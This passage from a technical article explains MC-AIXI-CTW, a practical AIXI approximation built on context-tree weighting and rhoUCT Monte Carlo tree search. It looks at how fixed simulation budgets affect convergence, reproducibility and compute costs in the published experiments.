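# Fixed simulation budgets in practical AIXI approximations

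## What is AIXI, and what does MC-AIXI-CTW put in its place?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts optimally in an environment it does not know. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Sequential decision theory specifies which action an agent should take once it has probabilities for the outcomes. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies those probabilities by weighing all computer programs that could have produced the data seen so far. No computer can carry out the resulting calculation.

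Researchers have nevertheless built programs that approximate AIXI. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) presented the first practical one, MC-AIXI-CTW, and tested it on small games and mazes. Before each move, the program samples possible futures from its model of the world to estimate which action will earn the most reward. The experimenter sets the number of samples, called the simulation budget, in advance. In the experiments, it was 500 in every domain while the agent was learning. AIXI's definition includes no simulation budget, but MC-AIXI-CTW needs one because it uses sampling to replace a part of AIXI's calculation that would take too long.

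### Cycles, percepts and environments

In each cycle, the agent sends one action to its environment, which returns one percept consisting of an observation and a reward. The agent's only information is the history, which is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the next $m$ cycles, where $m$ is the horizon.

Veness and colleagues define an environment as a family of probability distributions. For every sequence of $n$ actions $a_{1:n}$, the environment $\rho$ assigns a probability $\rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$ to every sequence of $n$ percepts $x_{1:n}$. One condition ties the distributions for different lengths together:

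$$\rho(x_{1:n-1} \mid a_{1:n-1}) = \sum_{x_n} \rho(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

The action $a_n$ does not appear on the left side, so an action cannot change the probability of earlier percepts. Dividing the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the chosen action.

This definition is very broad because it lets the next percept depend on the whole history in any way. Textbook reinforcement learning often assumes instead that the agent can see the state of the environment, and that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The definition describes both the true environment and the environment model, which is the agent's own distribution over percepts. In both cases actions go in and percepts come out, and the time the agent spends choosing is not represented.

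In the 4 × 4 Grid, one of the test domains, the agent can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the bottom right corner earns a reward of 1 and sends the agent to a random other cell, while every other move earns 0. The observation is always the same, so the agent never sees where it is and has to infer its position from its past moves and rewards. For example, after several moves to the right without a reward, moving down becomes a better choice than moving right again.

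### The AIXI equation

In cycle $t$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m-1}}\sum_{x_{t+m-1}}\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m-1}\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t+m-1})\,=\,x_{1:t+m-1}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

(Veness and colleagues let the last index run to $t+m$, which adds one cycle. Their later formula for planning counts exactly $m$ cycles, and the equation above follows that count.)

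The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program $q$ receives a list of actions and prints a list of percepts, so every program is a candidate for the environment. The last sum is over the programs that print exactly the percepts the agent has received so far, followed by one particular imagined future. Each contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of the weight. A program that gets a single past percept wrong drops out for good, and AIXI needs no other learning rule. To get the probability of the future given the past, one would divide by the total weight of the programs that match the past. The equation omits this division because the divisor is the same for every action and so doesn't affect which action is best.

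The expression in square brackets adds up the rewards along one imagined future. The alternating max and sum then combine all these futures into a value for each action available now. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each max takes the best action the agent could choose next. This calculation is called expectimax. Because every later max is inside the sums over earlier percepts, the agent can plan later actions that depend on what it will have seen by then.

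The value of responding to percepts can be calculated for the Tiger domain, also from the test set. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly with probability 0.85. Suppose an agent knows these rules and plans three cycles ahead. If it had to fix all three actions in advance, its best plan would be to listen three times, for a total of −3, since opening a door blindly gives −45 on average. If it can respond to percepts, it can listen twice, open the door indicated as safe if the two reports agree, and listen again if they don't. The two listens contribute −2, the cases of agreement add 4.975 on average, and the cases of disagreement subtract 0.255, for an expected total of 2.72.

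AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, which favours short programs (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may still beat AIXI in a particular environment. AIXI's performance also depends on the choice of prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls the "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI with this prior may never find out that the belief is false. In *AIXIJS*, a thesis on a later set of AIXI programs, Aslanides (2016) adds that AIXI does not explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, that is, to be sure of acting optimally in the long run.

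The calculation cannot be carried out in practice for two reasons, the first of which is the sum over programs. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can tell whether one that is still running will ever print the next percept. Veness and colleagues call AIXI "only asymptotically computable", but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that even this is too strong for the standard definition with an infinite horizon, which is not limit computable. If it were, some program could print a series of guesses that settles on the right answer. Such a program would be an anytime algorithm, meaning that one could stop it at any moment and still have an answer. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and such ties are hard to detect. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this problem. By also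 changing the definition of value, Leike and Hutter obtained a limit-computable version, though nobody knows how long the program has to run before its answer is close.

The second obstacle is expectimax. With a finite horizon and a computable model, it can be computed in finite time, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the horizon. For learning, MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the sum over programs with context-tree weighting (the CTW in the name), an efficient way of averaging over a large class of simple models. For planning, it replaces exact expectimax with rhoUCT, a Monte Carlo tree search that samples futures and concentrates on the promising ones. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still uses context-tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search to approximate AIXI.

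### The substitute for learning

A Bayesian agent can learn from any class of candidate environments. It gives each candidate a prior weight, then raises or lowers that weight according to how well the candidate predicts. Updating the weights directly takes at least one step per candidate for every new piece of experience, so a billion candidates require at least a billion steps each time. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) describes a data compression technique that avoids updating each candidate separately for one class, the prediction suffix trees.

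A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits just before it. It starts from the most recent bit and works backwards until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. For example, a tree might have three leaves: the first applies when the last bit was 1, the second when the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, and the third when the last two bits were both 0. After the sequence 1110, the second leaf applies, so if it holds 0.3, the tree predicts a 1 with probability 0.3. Branches can differ in length, up to a maximum depth $D$.

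The probabilities in the leaves come from counting. If a leaf has so far seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate of the probability that the next bit is 1 is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

After three ones and one zero, the estimated probability of a one is 3.5/5 = 0.7, slightly less than the raw frequency of 0.75. At a leaf without data, the estimate is 1/2. It never reaches 0 or 1, so every percept has a nonzero probability.

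Context-tree weighting uses all trees up to depth $D$ and gives each tree $M$ a weight $2^{-\Gamma(M)}$, where $\Gamma(M)$ is the length of a binary code for the tree's shape. The code has a 1 for every node that branches and a 0 for every leaf except those at depth $D$. For $D=3$, the three-leaf tree above has the code 10100, so its weight is 1/32. Larger trees have longer codes and smaller weights, and the weights of all trees add up to 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats this code length as a computable approximation of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore favors small trees where AIXI favors short programs.

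There are far too many trees to go through. At depth 5 there are already 458,330, and the number roughly squares with each further level. Context-tree weighting computes the exact weighted average without listing them. It keeps a single full tree with counts at every node, and computes for each inner node $n$

$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,\Pr\nolimits_{kt}(h_n)+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

Here $h_n$ is the bits that have followed context $n$, and $\Pr_{kt}(h_n)$ is the probability that the counting rule assigns to them. The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that branch again. A node at the maximum depth has only the counting term, with its full weight. Expanding the formula from the root down produces every tree once, with the right weight. A new bit changes only the $D+1$ nodes along one path, so the time per bit grows linearly with $D$.

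With $D=1$, the arithmetic can be done by hand. There are two trees, each with a starting weight of 1/2. The first uses no context, and the second uses the previous bit. Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, with the first bit serving only as context. The four predicted bits are two ones and two zeros, and under the first tree the counting rule gives them a probability of 9/384. The second tree keeps separate counts for each context, with two ones after a 0 and two zeros after a 1. Each pair has probability 3/8, so the four bits have probability 9/64, which is six times as high. The mixture therefore puts 6/7 of its weight on the second tree and assigns a probability of 0.79 to the next bit being a 1.

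To use this in an agent, Veness and colleagues write the history as a string of bits. The model uses the action bits as context but does not predict them, because the agent chooses them. A weakness of using a single tree to predict every bit of the percept is that the preceding bits alone may not reveal whether the next one belongs to the observation or the reward. The factored version, FAC-CTW, gives each percept bit its own context tree and multiplies their predictions. In the 4 × 4 Grid, an action takes two bits, and the observation and reward take one each. FAC-CTW therefore needs two trees, and the setting $D=96$ gives the agent a memory of 24 cycles.

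In the AIXI equation, one can rewrite the sum over programs as a sum over environments $\rho$, each with the weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. The change that FAC-CTW makes is then easy to state:

$$\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_{M}2^{-\Gamma(M)}\,\Pr(x_{1:n}\mid M,a_{1:n})$$

The second sum runs over combinations of trees, one for each percept bit, and $\Gamma(M)$ is now the total length of their codes. The rest of the equation is unchanged.

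Replacing AIXI's programs with FAC-CTW gives up much of its generality. In any computable environment $\mu$, the total expected squared error of AIXI's predictions stays below $K(\mu)\ln 2$, however many cycles the agent runs. FAC-CTW has a comparable guarantee only if the next percept depends on a fixed number of recent cycles through a fixed rule, and $D$ is large enough to cover those cycles. The total error then grows at most logarithmically with the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle shrinks towards zero.

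Even simple environments can fall outside this class. For example, a program of a few lines can give a reward every thirtieth cycle, whatever the agent does, and keep everything else constant. An agent that remembers 24 cycles forgets each reward before the next one is due. Other patterns fit into a tree but take very long to learn. If the next bit depends only on the bit ten places back, a suffix tree also has to branch on the nine irrelevant bits in between, which gives it 1,024 leaves that must each collect their own counts. Veness and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

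### Why planning needs sampling

FAC-CTW gives the agent probabilities it can compute, so exact expectimax becomes possible in principle. However, any percept may follow any action in each cycle, so the number of paths to check is the product of the number of actions and the number of percepts, raised to the power of the horizon $m$. The 4 × 4 Grid is a very simple test domain, with 4 actions and 2 possible percepts, since only the reward varies. With the horizon of 12 used in the experiments, exact expectimax would have to check $8^{12}$ = 68,719,476,736 paths for a single move.

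Veness and colleagues reached near-optimal play in this domain with 500 simulations per move, or one for every 137 million paths. Each move took 0.3 seconds on a 2.53 GHz workstation. At that speed, simulating every path separately would take about sixteen months per move. A program that shared the common beginnings of paths might reduce this to a month and a half. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), an earlier and shorter paper by the same group that used the unfactored model, reports 1,000 simulations for the Grid, which hardly changes the comparison.

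Exact search is much harder in domains with richer observations. In the group's version of Pacman, an observation takes 16 bits, so with 4 actions even a horizon of 4 cycles gives about $4.7\times10^{21}$ paths, not counting different rewards. Exact expectimax would evaluate all of them, even though the model assigns nearly all of them extremely low probability. Sampling avoids most of that work. The planner draws each imagined percept from the environment model according to its probability, so likely percepts come up often and most others never do.

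The planner now uses estimates instead of exact values, so the action that looks best after 500 simulations may not be the best one. RhoUCT's estimates approach the exact expectimax values under the agent's model as the number of simulations grows without limit. If FAC-CTW has learned the wrong probabilities, because the environment is outside its model class or the agent has seen too little of it, extra simulations only bring the agent closer to the best plan under an incorrect model.

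## What does one simulation do, and how do N of them choose an action?

RhoUCT, the planner in MC-AIXI-CTW, collects the results of its simulations in a search tree. The root represents the agent's current history, and every other node represents that history followed by some imagined actions and percepts. The tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action, and chance nodes, where the environment model supplies the next percept. These match the max and the sum in expectimax, respectively. For every node $h$, the planner stores a visit count $T(h)$ and an estimate $\hat V(h)$, which is the average reward that simulations have collected from that node onwards.

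After the last simulation, the program returns the action with the highest estimate at the root. In the pseudocode by Veness and colleagues, the loop runs until the agent is out of time, so a set number of simulations is only one possible stopping rule. MC-AIXI-CTW occasionally takes an exploratory action instead of the one the planner returns, because a planner with a short horizon misses any benefit of exploring that appears only beyond that horizon.

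### One simulation, step by step

A simulation has four phases: selection, expansion, rollout and backup. In the Tiger domain, suppose again that the agent knows the rules and plans three cycles ahead, and that the planner has already tried each of the three actions once at the root. When it tried listening, the simulated report placed the tiger on the left. The rollout then randomly chose to listen again and to open the tiger's door. The rewards were −1, −1 and −100, so the estimate for listening is −102. The estimates for opening either door are even lower.

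The next simulation begins with selection, in which the planner follows the existing tree from the root. It picks listening, and the model samples a report of "left" and a reward of −1. The tree already has a node for this history, so the planner chooses again from there. It has not tried any action at this node, so it picks one at random, in this case listening again. The model samples a second report of "left" and another −1.

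The tree has no node for this longer history, so the planner adds one (the expansion phase). One cycle remains before the horizon, and the planner fills it with a rollout, taking random actions without adding them to the tree. Here the random action opens the right door, and the model samples the gold, for a reward of 10.

In the backup phase, the program goes back along the path and updates every node it passed. If $R$ is the reward collected from node $h$ to the end of the simulation, the update is

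$$\hat V(h)\leftarrow\frac{T(h)\,\hat V(h)+R}{T(h)+1},\qquad T(h)\leftarrow T(h)+1$$

The new node starts with an estimate of 10. The simulation's total reward is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, so the estimate for listening at the root becomes the average of −102 and 8, which is −47.

Early estimates like these can be far from the true values because they depend heavily on random actions. In Tiger, a random action has an average reward of −30.3. Listening followed by two random actions therefore has an expected total reward of about −62, and opening a door followed by two random actions has about −106. The exact value of listening is 2.72. Random rollouts rank the actions correctly here, although both estimates are badly wrong. As the tree grows, deliberately chosen actions replace the random ones and the estimates improve. With unlimited simulations, the tree would reach the horizon everywhere and the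 rollout rule would no longer matter.

A budget of 500 simulations is far from that limit. Each simulation adds at most one decision node. In the 4 × 4 Grid, with 4 actions and 2 percepts, a complete tree has 584 decision nodes in its first three levels below the root, so 500 simulations can't fill even three levels of a search with a horizon of 12. The search can go deeper by concentrating on likely percepts and promising actions, but random actions are still likely to make up much of a typical simulation. The rollout rule therefore affects how well the agent plays at any realistic budget. Veness and colleagues used uniformly random rollout actions in their experiments unless they stated otherwise.

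### Updating and restoring the model

In the Tiger example, the model gave the second report of "left" a probability of 0.745 rather than 0.5 because the first imagined report had already changed the agent's beliefs. After two matching reports, the probability that the gold was behind the right door was 0.97. The planner gets these probabilities only if it updates the environment model after every imagined percept, as the agent would after a real one.

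A planner that kept its initial beliefs throughout the simulation would learn nothing from imagined reports, and could do no better than an agent that fixes all three actions in advance. Aslanides thinks a rational agent planning under uncertainty should simulate how its beliefs will change and how those changes will affect its later actions, a point he considers underemphasized.

When the simulation ends, the program has to remove the imagined percepts from the model, or the agent would learn from events that never happened. This takes fairly little computation with context-tree weighting, because the program can work backward through the imagined history and reverse the update for each bit. In the Grid, a simulation of 12 cycles contains 24 percept bits, and each bit affects about 97 nodes of a context tree, so each simulation requires roughly 2,300 node updates and as many reversals. With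 a budget of 500 simulations, a single move requires more than a million of each.

The time this takes does not depend on how long the agent has been running. Rebuilding the context trees from the real history after every simulation would take longer as the history grew. AIXIjs, the set of programs in Aslanides's thesis, saves its model's state before each simulation and reloads it afterwards.

### Dividing the simulations among the actions

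During selection, the planner has to decide which action to examine further. Actions with high averages deserve attention because they may be the best. Actions with few visits also deserve attention, since their averages may be low only by bad luck. RhoUCT balances the two with UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". This rule comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. At a decision node $h$ with $m$ cycles remaining, the planner selects the action $a$ with the highest value of

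$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $ha$ is the chance node that follows action $a$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest rewards possible in one cycle. Dividing by $m(\beta-\alpha)$ puts the estimates on the same scale in every domain. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks when the planner tries $a$ and grows slowly when it tries another action. An untried action has an infinite score, so the planner tries every action once before it repeats any.

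The constant $C$ sets the weight of the bonus. A small $C$ produces a deep tree that follows a few promising plans, and increasing $C$ makes the tree shallower, with more branches.

Suppose that $m=4$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $C=1$. Ten simulations have given "left" an average return of 2.0 from 6 visits, and "right" an average of 1.8 from 4 visits. The scores are

$$\text{left: }\frac{2.0}{4}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{6}}\approx 1.12,\qquad \text{right: }\frac{1.8}{4}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{4}}\approx 1.21$$

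An eleventh simulation would try "right", which has a lower average but a larger bonus because it has fewer visits. The agent chooses its final action using only the averages, so with a budget of 10 it goes left.

Now suppose the budget is 11 and the extra simulation returns 3.0. The average for "right" becomes (4 × 1.8 + 3.0)/5 = 2.04, and the agent goes right. Its history, model and horizon are the same as before. Any return above 2.8 would have changed the decision.

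A twelfth simulation could change the choice back. UCB would select "right" again because its score is 1.20, against 1.13 for "left". If this simulation returned 1.0, the average for "right" would fall to 1.87, and an agent with a budget of 12 would choose "left". More simulations make the estimates more reliable on average, but one more simulation can still turn a good decision into a bad one.

The two averages are too close to tell apart after only 11 simulations. They differ by 0.04, and if individual returns have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of that difference is about 0.6.

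(The example credits every simulation to one of the two actions. In the published pseudocode, the first simulation is a random rollout from the root that counts for neither. The same returns would then change the decision between budgets of 11 and 12.)

### Do the estimates converge?

Expectimax takes the value of the best action at each decision node, but rhoUCT stores an average over all the actions it has tried there. The two agree only if nearly all visits eventually go to the best action. In Tiger, after two matching reports and with one cycle left, opening the indicated door is worth 6.68, listening is worth −1, and opening the other door is worth −96.68. If the planner tries each action once, the expected average is −30.3. If 96 of 100 visits go to the best action, 3 to listening and 1 to the wrong door, the expected average is 5.4. With more visits, it approaches 6.68.

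This argument has to work at every level of the tree, because the estimate at one node feeds into the estimates above it. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a convergence result in 2006 for UCT, the algorithm that rhoUCT generalizes. UCT plans in problems where the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Veness and colleagues apply the result to rhoUCT by treating the whole history as the state. With a suitable $C$, it states that for every margin $\epsilon>0$

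$$\lim_{T(h)\to\infty}\Pr\bigl(|V(h)-\hat V(h)|\le\epsilon\bigr)=1$$

where $V(h)$ is the exact expectimax value. The probability of choosing a suboptimal action also goes to zero.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) explain in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the 2006 proof is incomplete. The standard theory of UCB assumes that each slot machine has a fixed payout distribution and that its payouts are independent. In a search tree, the return from an action depends on which actions the planner tries further down, and those choices change as the search goes on. One step of the proof relies on a form of independence that doesn't hold in a search tree. Shah and colleagues claim only that the proof doesn't establish that UCT's estimates converge, not that the estimates fail to converge.

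Their solution was to change the algorithm. If the planner has visited a node $t$ times and tried one of its actions $s$ times, the usual bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\log t/s}$. They replace it with one proportional to $t^{1/4}/\sqrt{s}$, which leads to more exploration. At $t=500$, the part that depends on $t$ is 4.7 instead of 2.5, and at a million visits it is 32 instead of 3.7. For this version, they prove that the error after $n$ simulations is at most

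$$\delta\varepsilon_0+O(n^{-1/2})$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the error of the value estimates at the leaves of the tree, and $\delta$ is a factor below 1 that depends on the tree's depth. Halving the second term of the error takes about four times as many simulations. Because the $O$ notation hides a constant, the formula doesn't give the size of the error for a budget of 500. It also doesn't cover rhoUCT, which uses the logarithmic bonus.

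Even a complete proof of the original convergence result would not show how well the planner performs at a particular budget. A planner that chose at random for its first $10^{100}$ simulations and then computed expectimax exactly would also converge to the right answer, but it would be useless at any budget that anyone could run.

### How slow can the search be?

UCT itself can take an extremely long time to find the best plan. The standard example is a chain of $D$ choices between stopping and continuing. With $D=4$, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.75, stopping after one step gives 0.5, after two steps 0.25, and after three steps 0. Continuing all four times gives 1. Until the search first reaches the end of the chain, the rewards it has observed suggest that stopping earlier is better.

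To reach the end, the planner has to choose "continue" at every step of the same simulation. At each step, stopping looks better by at least $1/D$, so the planner continues only when the exploration bonus outweighs this difference. If it has visited the next node along the chain $s$ times, the present node needs at least

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s}{2D^2}\right)$$

visits before the planner continues again. Once $s$ is much larger than $2D^2$, this number is enormous. It then becomes the $s$ in the requirement for the node before, and so on back to the root.

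*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first published in 2007) used this chain to show that the delay can grow as a tower of exponentials, $\exp(\exp(\cdots))$, whose height increases with $D$. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the proof for rewards between 0 and 1. For a chain of 16 choices, the corrected analysis shows that UCT needs at least $e^{e^{25}}$ simulations, a number with more than 31 billion digits, before it first finds the reward of 1. Trying every sequence of 16 choices once would take 65,536 attempts.

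These figures do not carry over directly to rhoUCT. Its random rollouts could find the reward by luck, although a rollout that starts after the first step of a 16-choice chain has only a 1 in 32,768 chance of doing so. RhoUCT also divides returns by the horizon. In a chain that gives a reward only once, at the end, this makes the differences between returns small compared with the exploration bonus. The planner then explores the chain more evenly, so the same problem appears only in longer chains. Neither feature gives a guarantee for a fixed $N$.

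Coquelin and Munos also proposed safer algorithms with guarantees for finite numbers of simulations. One of them, a modified UCT, has a larger exploration bonus near the root, where estimates take longest to settle. With high probability, the total reward that it loses by sampling worse leaves than the best one is bounded by an expression of order

$$(1+\sqrt2)^D\sqrt{n\log n}$$

plus a constant that depends on $D$. If each leaf pays between 0 and 1, then $n$ simulations can never lose more than $n$, so the bound is informative only once it falls below $n$. For a binary tree of depth 12 and a confidence of 95 percent, this happens after about 140 billion simulations. The tree has 4,096 leaves. The guarantee is mathematically valid, but it gives no help with choosing a budget in the hundreds.

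Worst cases like the chain are also a poor guide to how the search performs in ordinary domains. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) makes this point about Go, where UCT played well with far fewer simulations than the worst-case analyses require. The 4 × 4 Grid is also easier than the chain because the goal is never more than six moves away. Random rollouts can reach it by chance, and moving closer makes this more likely, so the planner gets useful evidence long before it has found a complete plan. Whether 500 simulations are enough depends on such features of the domain, and experimenters have to test it.

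### Keeping part of the tree between cycles

So far, each decision has started with an empty tree. After a real action and percept, though, the old tree may already contain a node for the resulting history. Veness and colleagues clear the tree in their pseudocode for simplicity, but they note that a program can keep the part below this node and delete the rest. The node then becomes the root for the next decision and keeps its visit counts and estimates.

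Aslanides explains that starting the search again from nothing can waste earlier simulations. UCB directs many simulations to the action that looks best, which is usually the one the agent then takes. If the percept that follows was also a likely one, the planner has already run many simulations of the agent's new situation.

AIXIjs keeps this subtree only if the information gain from the last percept was exactly zero, and otherwise clears the tree. Information gain is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which candidate environment is true, measured as the fall in the entropy of its weights. An agent that is still learning will therefore often start from scratch. Once it knows its environment, it can keep part of its tree in every cycle.

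This rule is stricter than Bayesian reasoning requires. The simulations that passed through the retained node had already updated the model on the imagined percept. When the same percept occurs in reality, the agent's new beliefs match those used in the simulations, so the simulation results remain relevant even if the percept was informative.

The old simulations also end one cycle too early. They ran $m$ cycles ahead from the previous root, which is only $m-1$ cycles ahead from the new one. If the program keeps their averages unchanged, it mixes returns over $m-1$ cycles with new returns over $m$ cycles. The effect fades as new simulations accumulate, but it may influence the choice of action when the budget is small.

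When the program keeps the subtree, more than $N$ simulations can contribute to a decision. Suppose that $N=600$ and that 400 of these simulations try the action the agent then takes. If 300 of the 400 also imagined the percept that follows, the next decision starts with 300 visits and ends with 900. If half of all visits carry over in every cycle, the total settles at 1,200, twice the stated budget. In general, if a fraction $f$ carries over each time, the total approaches

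$$\frac{N}{1-f}$$

The same $N$ can therefore represent different amounts of evidence in two programs, or in the same program before and after it has learned its environment. The time spent on new simulations still depends only on $N$.

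## Who sets the budget, and on what grounds?

Whoever runs MC-AIXI-CTW or AIXIjs can limit the search before each move by time or by number of simulations. Both kinds of limit appear in the published work, and the choice affects whether others can repeat an experiment.

### Seconds or simulations

Veness and colleagues wrote their pseudocode for a time limit, with a loop that runs "until out of time". RhoUCT is an anytime algorithm, so the agent can use whatever computing time it has for each decision. But their results tables list numbers of simulations. They seem to have set the count and measured the time, since the counts are round and the search times are not (25,000 simulations and 10.6 seconds, for example).

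Aslanides nevertheless describes their reference implementation as stopping on a clock. AIXIjs uses a fixed count instead, which he chose to keep his experiments consistent. In his pseudocode, the loop ends when a counter reaches $\kappa$. (The printed version never increases the counter, so a program that followed it literally would search forever.)

With a fixed simulation count, a slow computer takes longer than a fast one but chooses the same action, provided that both run the same program with the same random numbers. With a time limit, the fast computer completes more simulations and may choose a different action. In the earlier example, the agent went left after 10 simulations and right after 11. Even the same computer may choose differently when a run is repeated, because other programs running at the same time can reduce the number of simulations it completes. A fixed count is therefore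 better for reproducible experiments. However, it does not limit how long a move takes, so a robot that must react within a tenth of a second needs a time limit.

Speeding up the program also has different effects under the two rules. Noah (2026), in *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, reports that a new version of MC-AIXI-CTW ran faster than a Python version and the C++ reference version in every configuration tested, though these are the developer's own benchmarks. A program that is twice as fast plays exactly as well as before under a fixed count and finishes in half the time, but under a time limit it runs about twice as many simulations per move and will probably play better.

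Neither limit is an input to the environment model, and the budget doesn't influence individual simulations either. In the AIXIjs pseudocode, the planner receives $\kappa$, but the routine that runs a single simulation receives only the tree, the history and the remaining horizon. The UCB rule uses the number of visits so far, not the number still to come. Given the same random numbers, a search with a budget of 500 therefore begins with the same 100 simulations as a search with a budget of 100.

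This lets the search stop at any moment, but the planner cannot adjust its choices as the simulations run out. If only ten remain and two actions are nearly tied, it might make sense to use all ten on those two. RhoUCT may instead use some of them on a third action that it has sampled less, as though the search would continue.

### The settings in the published experiments

Veness and colleagues first let the agent learn a model of each domain and then tested the learned model without exploration. The learning budget stayed at 500 in all nine domains, while the other settings varied:

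| Domain | $D$ | $m$ | Percept bits | $D\times m\times$ percept bits | $\epsilon$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 32 | 10 | 2 | 640 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Cheese Maze | 96 | 8 | 9 | 6,912 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 9 | 4,320 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 11 | 4,224 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | 96 | 12 | 2 | 2,304 | 0.9 | 0.9999 |
| TicTacToe | 64 | 9 | 21 | 12,096 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
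| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 32 | 4 | 4 | 512 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
| Kuhn Poker | 42 | 2 | 7 | 588 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Pacman | 96 | 4 | 24 | 9,216 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

The settings are the tree depth $D$, the horizon $m$, and two parameters, $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, that control how often the agent explores at random. The product in the middle column roughly measures the work in one simulation.

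Larger values of $D$ and $m$ make the agent more capable, but computing time grows in proportion to each, so the authors looked for a suitable compromise in each domain. The paper gives no reason for choosing 500 simulations, or for using the same number everywhere. The domains needed different amounts of search. When the authors tested the learned models, near-optimal play took 250 simulations per move in the easiest domains and 25,000 in the hardest.

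The group did state a limit on computing time for one of the competing algorithms, U-Tree. They chose settings that would let it complete 50,000 cycles in each domain within two days.

A similar limit may explain the learning budget of 500 simulations per move, because learning takes many cycles. In Tiger, the agent needed 25,000 cycles of experience to play almost optimally. At the speed the group measured, searching in every cycle takes about an hour and a half with 500 simulations per move, and about three days with 25,000 simulations per move. This would explain a budget in the hundreds, but not why they chose 500 rather than 300 or 1,000.

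The learning budget can also affect the model. The agent's actions determine which percepts it receives, and the context trees can only count what the agent has experienced. If poor estimates steer the agent away from part of a domain, the model will have little data about that part. Running more simulations during testing can't supply the missing experience.

### Equal budgets, unequal computation

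The earlier count of node updates in the 4 × 4 Grid is one case of a general formula. Veness and colleagues give the time for one simulation as

$$O\bigl(D\,m\,\log(|\mathcal O||\mathcal R|)\bigr)$$

where $|\mathcal O|$ and $|\mathcal R|$ are the numbers of possible observations and rewards. With logarithms to base 2, the last factor is the number of percept bits, so the expression corresponds to the product in the table. The time for a whole move is $N$ times as long.

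Measured in node updates, one simulation of TicTacToe takes about 24 times as much work as one of Rock-Paper-Scissors. With 500 simulations per move, TicTacToe uses about 6 million updates and Rock-Paper-Scissors about 256,000. Rock-Paper-Scissors would need about 11,800 simulations per move to match TicTacToe's number of updates.

The measured difference in time is smaller than the formula suggests. Dividing the reported search times by the number of simulations gives about 1.6 milliseconds per simulation for TicTacToe and 0.5 for Rock-Paper-Scissors. The formula describes how the work grows and leaves out tasks such as choosing actions and creating nodes in the search tree. Still, 500 simulations can represent quite different amounts of computation.

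In AIXIjs, the comparison depends on the type of agent as well as the domain. Its standard Bayesian agent keeps an explicit list of candidate environments and updates all of them in every simulated cycle. Aslanides gives the time per move as

$$O\bigl(m\,\kappa\,|\mathcal M|\,|\mathcal A|\bigr)$$

for $|\mathcal M|$ candidate environments and $|\mathcal A|$ actions. (This is a loose upper bound. Choosing an action and updating the model are separate steps, so their costs add up, and $m\kappa(|\mathcal M|+|\mathcal A|)$ would be enough.)

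Another agent in AIXIjs uses Thompson sampling: it picks one candidate at random, according to the candidates' current weights, and plans as if that candidate were the true environment. This removes the factor $|\mathcal M|$ from the planning time. On a 10 × 10 grid, the standard agent may have close to 100 candidates, so each of its simulated cycles can require close to 100 times as many model updates. Two agents with $\kappa=600$ therefore simulate the same number of futures, but one may need far more computing time. An experiment that gives them equal $\kappa$ shows how well each uses its simulations. Testing which plays better in a given time would require letting the faster agent run more simulations.

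### Why the agent needs a separate exploration rule

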